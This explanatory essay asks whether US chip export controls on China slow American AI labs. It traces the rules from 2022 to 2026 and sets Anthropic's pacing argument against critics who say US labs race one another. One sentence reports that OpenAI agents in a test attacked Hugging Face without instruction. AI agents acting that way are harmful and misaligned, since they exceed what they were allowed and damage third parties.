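# Do chip export controls on China also slow AI progress in the United States?

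## What the chip controls restrict, and what slowing the leader means

The United States restricts sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and of the machines that make those chips. Under these export controls, sellers need a licence from the US government, which often refuses to grant one. The current series of controls began in October 2022 under President Biden. President Trump's administration has since loosened some of them and tightened others. Officials say the controls are meant to keep powerful computing out of Chinese weapons and preserve an American lead in AI.

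People disagree about whether the controls also change the pace of AI in the United States. Some argue that holding Chinese developers back slows the leading American labs, or at least leaves them free to slow down, because a rival that is further behind puts less pressure on them. Others answer that US companies mostly race one another, that chips denied to China speed up the American labs, or that the controls cost US firms money and intensify competition between the two governments. Below, "the leader" means the leading US labs and "the rival" means the leading Chinese ones.

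### Why a few countries can withhold the chips

Developers train a large AI model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it, using an enormous body of text and other data. A modern training run would take one chip centuries, so developers split the work among many thousands of chips running in parallel. The processing capacity developers have for training and running models is called compute.

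AI models have tended to improve predictably as developers train them with more compute, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) traces the 2022 controls to officials who had followed this research and concluded that access to the best chips would decide who could build AI at scale. Serving users also takes chips, and it has taken more of them since developers began building models that reason at length before they answer. A lab short of compute has to choose between training its next model and serving its existing customers. This tradeoff matters most at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time.

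Very few companies supply these chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 67 percent in the last quarter of 2025, Google's at 18 percent and Amazon's at 11 percent, with China's Huawei holding a small but growing share. These shares count chips by designer, not by current owner. The American designers mostly rely on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture their processors. They pair the processors with high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from South Korea. This stacked memory supplies data fast enough to keep a processor busy.

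The factories in turn depend on a few toolmakers. American Action Forum names five main ones: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, which cost more than $100 million each.

The US foreign direct product rule applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, as nearly all advanced chips are, so Washington can block a chip that never enters the United States. Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls on chipmaking tools similar to the American ones soon after October 2022. In China, Huawei designs chips and SMIC manufactures them, but SMIC still cannot make the most advanced chips and is adding capacity slowly, which the Hindustan Times attributed largely to its trouble getting high-end tools.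 A ban on chips alone would leave Chinese factories with a captive home market, and the ban on tools keeps them from supplying it quickly.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

Starting in 2018, the United States pressed the Netherlands to keep EUV machines away from SMIC. Without that pressure, AI Frontiers estimates, China would have had its first one in 2019. The broader controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department released new rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which grants or refuses export licences. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, or goods bound for supercomputers or advanced chip factories there. For Chinese-owned factories above a set level of sophistication, licence applications faced a "presumption of denial", which means that BIS refuses unless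 the applicant can show a strong reason to approve. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories. In its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS justified the controls on military and human-rights grounds, citing weapons of mass destruction, faster battlefield decisions and surveillance of Chinese citizens, but not the pace of American labs.

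Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower links to neighbouring chips, which kept them under the 2022 limits. On 17 October 2023 BIS restricted these versions too, in the package announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). It replaced the test of link speed with one of computing power, measured as "total processing performance" (TPP). Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the main thresholds as a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more combined with a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Density is computing power relative to chip size, and testing it stops buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of the time, has a TPP of about 16,000. BIS also extended its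 licence requirements to 43 countries to catch chips reaching China through third parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

The next round, on 2 December 2024, targeted China's ability to make its own chips. BIS said in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that the aim was to impair Chinese production of chips for advanced weapons and AI. According to MeriTalk, the round covered 24 types of chipmaking tool, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign parties that need a special licence to receive American goods.

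In 2025 the US both tightened and loosened its chip controls. The outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, though it kept the older controls on China (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). Nvidia had been selling China the H20, a weaker chip built to fit under the 2023 limits. In April the administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which halted sales, and in July it said it would grant the licences.

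On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January 2026. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, BIS replaced presumed denial with case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay, that production for China will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users, and that shipments to China will not exceed half the amount of that product it has shipped to US customers. These conditions make sense only if Chinese and American buyers compete for the same chips.

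China then turned the offer down. Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026) notes that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said as early as January that China was rejecting the H200. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) describes an August filing in which Nvidia told US securities regulators that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products. The Hindustan Times attributed the refusal to a push to make Chinese companies buy domestic chips. The number of American approvals therefore doesn't show how many chips arrived. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).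 Nvidia reported "limited shipments", which it stopped in November.

By then many Chinese companies were getting compute through remote access, which means renting chips in data centres abroad instead of buying and importing them. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover this service. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud businesses, and he pointed to a boom in data centres in Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank cited by the Hindustan Times, estimates that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth.

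On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to restrict the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. A scandal over Megaspeed prompted it. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents compute to Chinese firms, and US authorities are investigating it for possible diversion of Nvidia chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, by a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), far fewer than in the clusters that train frontier models. Data centres that already serve such clients at this scale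 have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts computing for systems that only recommend products or content. It separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and Congress has not done so. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has authority for everything in the rule. The bill is one of at least four on chip exports that lawmakers were pressing in November, when Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that Republicans wanted to attach restrictions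 to the annual defence bill.

### Two speeds and a gap

People who ask whether the controls "slow AI" may be asking about how fast the rival improves, how fast the leader improves, or the gap between them, meaning how many months after the leader the rival reaches the same capability. The controls are meant to slow the rival, while commentators usually report the gap. The argument about American labs concerns the leader's speed, which can't be inferred from either of the other two measures.

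Suppose a test scores AI models in points, with the leader at 120 and the rival at 114, and both gain 12 points a year. The leader scored 114 six months ago, so the rival is six months behind, about the gap the Hindustan Times reported for Chinese labs in late 2026. If controls then halve the rival's gains to 6 points a year, the gap after two years depends on how much the leader has improved.

| Case | Leader's speed (points a year) | Rival's speed (points a year) | Leader after two years | Rival after two years | Gap |
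|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 12 | 12 | 144 | 138 | 6 months |
| Controls work, leader slows down | 9 | 6 | 138 | 126 | 16 months |
| Controls work, leader holds steady | 12 | 6 | 144 | 126 | 18 months |
| Controls work, leader speeds up | 18 | 6 | 156 | 126 | 20 months |
| Controls fail, leader speeds up | 18 | 12 | 156 | 138 | 12 months |

In the steady leader's row, for example, the leader passed 126 points after six months and the rival reached that score after 24, so the gap is 18 months. The gap roughly triples in all three cases where the controls work, and an observer with real, noisy benchmarks would struggle to tell 16 months from 20, even though the fastest leader has gained 36 points and the slowest 18. In the last row, the gap doubles although the rival has lost nothing.

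The global frontier moves at the speed of whoever leads, so the rival's speed doesn't affect it as long as the leader stays ahead. Halving the rival's speed would not by itself change the date when the world first sees a model at 144 points. The exception is a rival that would otherwise overtake the leader. A rival that gained 18 points a year against the leader's 12 would draw level after a year and then set a faster pace, so controls that prevented this would slow the frontier without changing the leader's speed. China's lag has held at around six months for some time, which gives no sign that it will overtake. Unless the rival would overtake, the controls can slow the frontier only by changing what the leader does.

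### Automatic and permitted slowing

Chip controls might slow AI progress in the United States in two ways. *Automatic slowing* is the claim that the leader eases off without deciding to, because a distant rival puts less pressure on it. The reasoning is that companies spend more and release sooner when they fear being overtaken, so some of that spending stops when the fear fades. *Permitted slowing* is the claim that a wide gap lets the leader choose to slow down without being overtaken. A company's management, several companies by agreement, or a government would have to make that choice. The usual motive would be pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

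The table shows how long a pause the permission might allow. With no controls, the leader is six points ahead of a rival that gains 12 points a year, so it could stand still for six months before the rival caught up. With controls and a steady leader, it is 18 points ahead of a rival that gains 6 points a year, so it could stand still for three years. That is longer than the 18-month gap because the rival advances at half the speed the leader did before stopping. Both figures assume that the rival keeps its pace when the leader stops, but a rival that had been learning from the leader's models might slow down too.

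If American labs keep working at full speed while China falls far behind, the claim that the controls automatically slow those labs looks wrong. The claim that the controls allow them to slow down could still be true, because the labs may choose not to. Faster progress than last year wouldn't disprove either claim, because "slower" here means slower than the same labs would have moved without the controls.

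Controls on China could alter the leader's speed through five channels, some of which may pull against others:

- Pressure: American labs may hurry less when the nearest Chinese competitor is far behind, unless they were hurrying because of each other.
- Chip supply: processors and factory capacity that would have served Chinese buyers can go to American data centres instead, which would speed the leader up.
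- Sales revenue: Nvidia and the toolmakers lose Chinese income that could have paid for research on the next generation of chips, on which the American labs depend.
- Exchange of ideas: Chinese labs publish methods and release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a weaker Chinese industry may leave American researchers with less to borrow.
- Government policy: a wide lead may make officials in Washington readier to regulate AI, while a contest that the controls have embittered may make them readier to subsidise it and clear its path.

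## The case that holding China back lets everyone go slower

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has argued since early 2025 that chip controls on China would give American labs time to be careful. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is one of the labs that would do the slowing. Amodei's main reason for supporting the controls is that he doesn't want authoritarian governments to lead in AI, but he has added an argument about pace, which has four steps:

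1. Evenly matched rivals can't afford caution, because one could overtake while the other stopped to work on safety.
2. Advanced chips are the ingredient of frontier AI that the United States and its allies can withhold.
3. Withholding them slows the rival and widens the gap.
4. A wider gap takes pressure off the leader, or gives it time to spend on safety without losing first place.

Holding China back could slow US AI progress automatically by reducing the pressure to compete. It could also give the United States a lead, which would allow it to slow down and work on safety. Amodei and most of the people who agree with him make the second argument, which depends on somebody deciding to use the lead that way.

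### Why chips might make caution affordable

In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States and China were evenly matched, both would rationally keep advancing the technology because of its economic and military value. Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often warn that China will jump ahead if America slows down. Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". He still wants regulation, and he sees export controls as a way to regulate without letting China jump ahead.

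A treaty could also let both sides slow down. Amodei thinks governments should try for one but expects little from it, since nobody can enforce an agreement between two hostile powers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more specific reason for doubt in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. If a few months' lead in AI could decide which country dominates, a country that secretly broke the treaty might gain a permanent advantage, so each side would have reason to cheat first.

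Supporters of this argument focus on chips because Washington can do little about China's other strengths. The former State Department official David Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that China has world-class engineers, enormous energy resources and a government able to mobilise money, but that compute would probably decide the competition. Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told senators that chips and the tools to make them were the most significant factor the United States could control. Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chip shipments and had never been money, according to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

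Amodei told ChinaTalk that people should expect chip smuggling despite the controls, and that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips of various kinds. But a million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he thinks the controls can prevent purchases on that scale. He also conceded that Chinese chipmakers will probably catch up over 10 to 15 years. That matters little to his case, because he expects the critical period for AI to fall between 2026 and 2030.

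Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, explains how a chip shortage could keep widening the gap between American and Chinese models. Labs use compute to run experiments, and running more of them leads to more efficient ways to train models. AI models now do some of this research, so a lab with more compute and better models should also improve its methods faster. On this account, better engineering can't make up for a lack of chips for long, because finding better methods also takes chips.

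### From winning the race to pacing it

Amodei's first articles on export controls were about keeping America ahead in AI. On 6 January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) in The Wall Street Journal, calling for both strong export controls and a push to develop AI at home. Later that month, DeepSeek's new models came close to the best American ones at a lower cost, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), whose central passages are reproduced in a LessWrong post, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that the controls keep democracies at the front of AI development and are "not a way to duck the competition". If China couldn't get millions of chips, he expected that only the United States and its allies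 would have the most powerful models, at least for a time. He makes neither version of the slowing argument in these passages.

Amodei made that argument in the ChinaTalk interview about a week later. He said a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its adversary back. The faster a lab moves, though, the less time it has to be careful. Export controls avoid part of this trade-off because they widen the gap without hurrying the leader. "Let's say we're two years ahead," he said, and suggested that the United States might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. The controls would permit this slowdown. Amodei called them his best guess and said the approach might prove futile.

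Anthropic has never asked for controls instead of acceleration, though. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra said that the company supports export controls and also works to remove power and permitting barriers so that America can build more AI infrastructure. Amodei had also said that the United States would need "some amount of acceleration".

In January 2026, just after the US government opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Amodei spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to the Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei expected human-level AI within a year or two but said he would prefer Hassabis's slower timeline of five to ten years. When the moderator suggested that he could just slow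 down, Amodei said he couldn't, because adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling the chips, he said, the contest would be "between me and Demis" rather than between two countries, and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out.

The Davos remark is the strongest version of the argument that holding China back lets everyone go slower, but it has two problems. A ban on chip sales would not remove China from the race, since Chinese labs already had chips and could smuggle or rent more. And even if Amodei and Hassabis agreed on a pace for Anthropic and Google, they would still have to persuade other American frontier labs, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to keep to it.

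Anthropic came closest to the automatic version of this argument in *2028*, published in May 2026. It wrote that companies in both countries are likely to feel more pressure to release models quickly, without prudent safety measures, if Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind. Governments might also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This suggests that companies would hurry less if China were further back. But the argument is more about how carefully labs test a model before release than how fast they make the next one more capable. A larger lead over China would also slow American labs only if China had been a large part of the pressure on them.

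The paper's favourable scenario for 2028 does not include a slowdown. Anthropic estimated that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the gaps in the controls and stopped Chinese labs from copying American models. In the scenario, American labs have that lead and are still releasing models with sudden large gains in capability, while American companies and agencies adopt AI faster than before. The lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules for the technology, but Anthropic did not say whether those rules would limit the speed of development.

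In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that labs "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had told them to. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step.

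Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. The request on remote access was a change of emphasis. In 2025 Amodei was less worried about chips that labs rent than about chips they own, because the owner can cut off a renter at once, whereas a lab with its own chips can keep training new models.

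The controls play a smaller part in this plan than in the Davos remark. They protect the American lead while companies and governments agree to slow down, and Amodei no longer suggests that cutting off chips would be enough. He wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The plan therefore requires China's cooperation while also trying to hold China back, and China's state-run Global Times dismissed it as a Cold War playbook. Amodei's follow-up essay turns to the domestic half of the plan and proposes principles for AI legislation. One of those listed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) is a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.

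### What six months of caution costs

Amodei's two-year example treats the lead as time the United States can use to slow down. If the United States reaches each new level of capability 24 months before China and then pauses for six months while China keeps to its schedule, the lead falls to 18 months. With a seven-month lead, the same pause would leave the United States only one month ahead.

Labs could also slow down without stopping, which is what Amodei means by pacing. At half speed, the leader loses one month of its lead every two months.

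| Lead at the start | Lead after a six-month stop | Time at half speed before the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months | 48 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| 7 months | 1 month | 14 months |

These figures assume that the rival improves as fast as the leader used to, and that it keeps going when the leader slows.

A seven-month lead was realistic when Amodei gave his example. Kowatek's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes his January essay as saying that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older. By his estimate, six months of caution would have used up more than half of the real lead, and possibly nearly all of it, though he was describing what the controls might make possible later.

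How long a country can pause also depends on how much of its lead it insists on keeping. Aschenbrenner wrote that a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety. If the United States wanted to keep a lead of at least two months, a seven-month lead would allow a five-month pause, and a 24-month lead would allow a 22-month pause. The longer lead is a little over three times the shorter one, but it allows a pause more than four times as long. Widening a narrow lead is therefore more useful to someone who wants to slow down than the raw number of months suggests.

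By the same arithmetic, the September essay looks more demanding than the 2025 example. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. If the United States slowed down alone to gain that time, one year would use up half of a 24-month lead and two years would use up all of it. American labs now lead by about six months, which is too short for either. The controls would first have to widen the gap a great deal, or China would have to slow down too.

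Amodei also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that the essay asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at once, and never resolves the tension. The two aims are partly compatible. If controls lengthened the lead from seven months to 24, American labs could give up as many as 17 months and still have the lead they would have had without the controls. But a government that wanted the largest possible lead would not want them to give up any of it.

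### Who else makes the argument

Aschenbrenner made much of this argument before Amodei did. He wanted the United States to have a healthy lead, perhaps two years, so that it could "cash in" part of it at a dangerous moment. It might delay for about six months while AI systems were rapidly improving themselves, or move a large share of compute from making models more capable to making them safe. He expected that with a lead of only two months, the United States would almost certainly race without restraint. So he too treated slowing down as something a large lead would permit but not guarantee, though he thought a close rival would push American labs to hurry.

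Alberto Romero, who writes about AI, read Amodei's September essay in the same way. His *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* argues that the West could slow down without losing its dominance, because China is too far behind. Romero treats the gap as already there, whereas Amodei wants the government to widen and defend it.

A 2026 blog post, *America First*, makes a different argument for how everyone could go slower. If Chinese labs make much of their progress by learning from American models, slower American progress would slow them too, even without a treaty. The leader would lose less than a month of its lead for each month it waited, so even a seven-month lead might allow a long pause. The post admits that this is speculation. The argument also weakens the case for using chip controls to make a slowdown possible, because a rival that depends on the leader's models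 can't easily pass a leader that has stopped releasing them.

All three of these writers leave it to American companies or the US government to decide whether to slow down. None of them supports the controls on the grounds that the controls alone would slow AI everywhere.

### What else has to be true

The four steps depend on several further premises, the first being that the lead survives theft. A Chinese lab that stole a finished American model could close the gap immediately, however few chips it had for training. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years isn't feasible and that keeping the best models from foreign governments for even that long would be "quite challenging". The LessWrong post on his DeepSeek essay objected that China and several other countries could, by default, steal the first such models almost immediately. The post also gave the best reply available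 to Amodei, that China might still lack the chips to run a stolen model on a competitive scale.

American companies also have to restrain one another. Amodei argues that they can because they are all subject to the same law, so a lab that follows a safety rule knows its domestic competitors must follow it too. No such authority governs both the United States and China, which is why he treats the race among American labs as solvable and the race with China as something to win. But in the September essay he acknowledged that some forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult and will need government support. The New Indian Express describes this support as a waiver from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors to agree on how fast they will develop their products. The approach therefore depends on the government's cooperation, and KPBS reports that President Trump has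 called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could help China.

To pause without losing its lead, the leader has to know how far ahead it is. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months ahead" but called such estimates uncertain. A three-month error matters little when the lead is two years, but a lab that believed it was seven months ahead when it was really four would end a six-month pause two months behind.

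Finally, the time gained has to be useful. Amodei wrote in September that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks researchers could learn a great deal from current models. If he is right, a lead is most useful when models are advanced enough to study but not yet dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less useful after that.

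### Anthropic's interest in the policy

Anthropic would gain commercially from much of what Amodei recommends. Chinese labs sell capable models at a fraction of American prices, and NDTV describes them as a threat to the market share of Anthropic and OpenAI. Having fewer chips would make it harder for those labs to improve their models and serve customers. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that American hardware should not power Chinese data centres, either to help them reach the frontier or "to compete with U.S. companies".

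Pacing could also protect Anthropic's position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Karpf, who studies political communication, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A common limit on pace would tend to keep companies in their current order, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let labs do safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

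Some of Anthropic's choices have cost it business. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms based in China and other restricted countries, and Chhabra testified that no other frontier lab had gone that far. Amodei was also asking for chip controls before Anthropic led the industry. Still, tighter controls would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors straight away, and Washington could impose them without asking Anthropic to give anything up. The slowdown, the other half of Amodei's proposal, would limit Anthropic's own work, but it depends mostly on laws and agreements that don't yet exist.

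## The case that US labs keep their pace whatever China does

Amodei said at Davos that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, he and Hassabis could agree on a pace. His critics think that competition among American companies already sets the pace. They add that nothing obliges a leader to use its lead to be more cautious, and that companies and officials would keep citing China as a reason to hurry even if China fell much further behind.

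### The nearest competitor is American

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, has made this case in several papers and articles. He and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, "is being run between U.S. companies". In another essay, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he called the US-China race for AI dominance largely a fiction, because almost nobody outside the West promotes strong forms of the idea. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, describes two races, one between the superpowers and one between about five companies, "perhaps just two".

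The companies compete for customers, investors and staff. Karpf describes them as racing "to win market share and attract investor cash". He notes that Anthropic was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion, and that its competitors were paying top engineers eight- or nine-figure sums. Chinese labs may take some of the American labs' customers, but they are much less likely to take their researchers or investors. A lab that wins the market also has to keep competing because, as an article in Lawfare points out, AI products show few network effects, which keep people on a service because everyone else already uses it.

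Suppose two American labs are a month apart and the best Chinese lab is six months behind the leader. If only the leading lab stops work, its American competitor catches up in a month. That would still be true if export controls put the Chinese lab 18 months behind.

| Who pauses | Longest pause with China 6 months behind | Longest pause with China 18 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| The leading US lab alone | 1 month | 1 month |
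| All US labs together | 6 months | 18 months |

The one-month gap is invented, and the table assumes that everyone who doesn't pause keeps improving at the leader's old speed. On these assumptions, the controls give American labs no extra time for caution unless the labs act together, in which case the controls triple the time available. This is a strong objection to the claim that the controls slow American labs automatically. It also weakens the claim that the controls permit them to slow down, but only if the labs can't coordinate. Alberto Romero thinks OpenAI and Anthropic now dominate the frontier, which would leave fewer companies to persuade, although a third lab could catch up while those two paused. Martin warned in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even after its leaders had asked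 for one.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also argue that China isn't racing to AGI. Most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close, and its plans focus on spreading AI through the economy. Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise compute. The Chinese lab Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

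This evidence supports weaker conclusions about pace than it seems to. A Chinese company can put pressure on an American one by selling a good, cheap model, whatever the Chinese government thinks about AGI. China's restraint may also partly result from the controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on compute wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. All these observations were made when China was already short of chips, so they can't show how hard it would push if it had as many as it wanted.

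### Nobody has to spend the lead on caution

Even if the American labs merged into one, ending the competition among them, the merged lab could still use an 18-month lead to build its next model sooner. This is a commitment problem, because whoever promises caution now will have reason to break that promise later. People who argue that a lead would let labs slow down ask for the lead first and offer the caution afterwards. By then, those who hold the lead may prefer to sell more or get further ahead. Labs that all sincerely wanted to slow down would not face this temptation, but each might still keep going for fear of the others.

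In his September essay, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He sets no minimum for how much they should slow down. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks which capabilities that lead refers to, how large it has to be and how long it has to last. Unless someone answers those questions in advance, whoever is ahead can always decide that the lead is still too small to allow a slowdown.

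Amodei proposes putting independent evaluators inside each lab, partly to solve this problem. He calls this the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them, whereas Anthropic can revise its own proposals when they become inconvenient. He also expects the evaluators, who would earn a fraction of what the lab's staff earn, to end up applying for jobs there. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which makes the evaluator financially dependent on the lab it checks. Even so, an outsider with full access could expose a broken promise, which gives a lab more reason to keep its promises.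 Evaluators can only do this, however, if the lab has promised to slow down in the first place.

### Controls as half of winning

Many supporters of the controls want to speed up American AI as well as hold China back, and they often ask for both in the same document. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, more federal research money and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, according to Transformer. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a group of democracies scale up quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips.

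Later documents are blunter about the aim of staying ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes two examples. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In December 2025 Chhabra faulted the Biden administration for not acting fast enough to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI". People with these aims would see slowing down as a waste of what the controls had gained.

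A US government can want to speed up AI development at home while loosening chip controls on China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race", and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes its statement that it is "imperative" for America and its allies to win. Yet the same administration let Nvidia resume some chip sales to China, which angered security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which gave him a reason to sell chips widely. Lifting the controls therefore wouldn't remove the wish to accelerate.

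Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, attacked Sacks's position on its own terms. He wrote that a government that puts winning first should at least "try and actually win it", and so should keep the chips. Mowshowitz himself disagrees with putting victory over China ahead of human survival. In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that urging officials to race better is the opposite of what would promote international cooperation. So someone who wants everyone to slow down can strengthen the controls with an argument that also supports going faster.

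### China as the reason to hurry

American technology companies were warning about China years before Chinese labs came close to the frontier. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, including in support of looser copyright rules.

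The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race with China "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. If companies want to move fast for other reasons and mainly use China as a justification, setting China back won't slow them. As the US lead grows, they can switch from warning about losing it to warning about wasting it.

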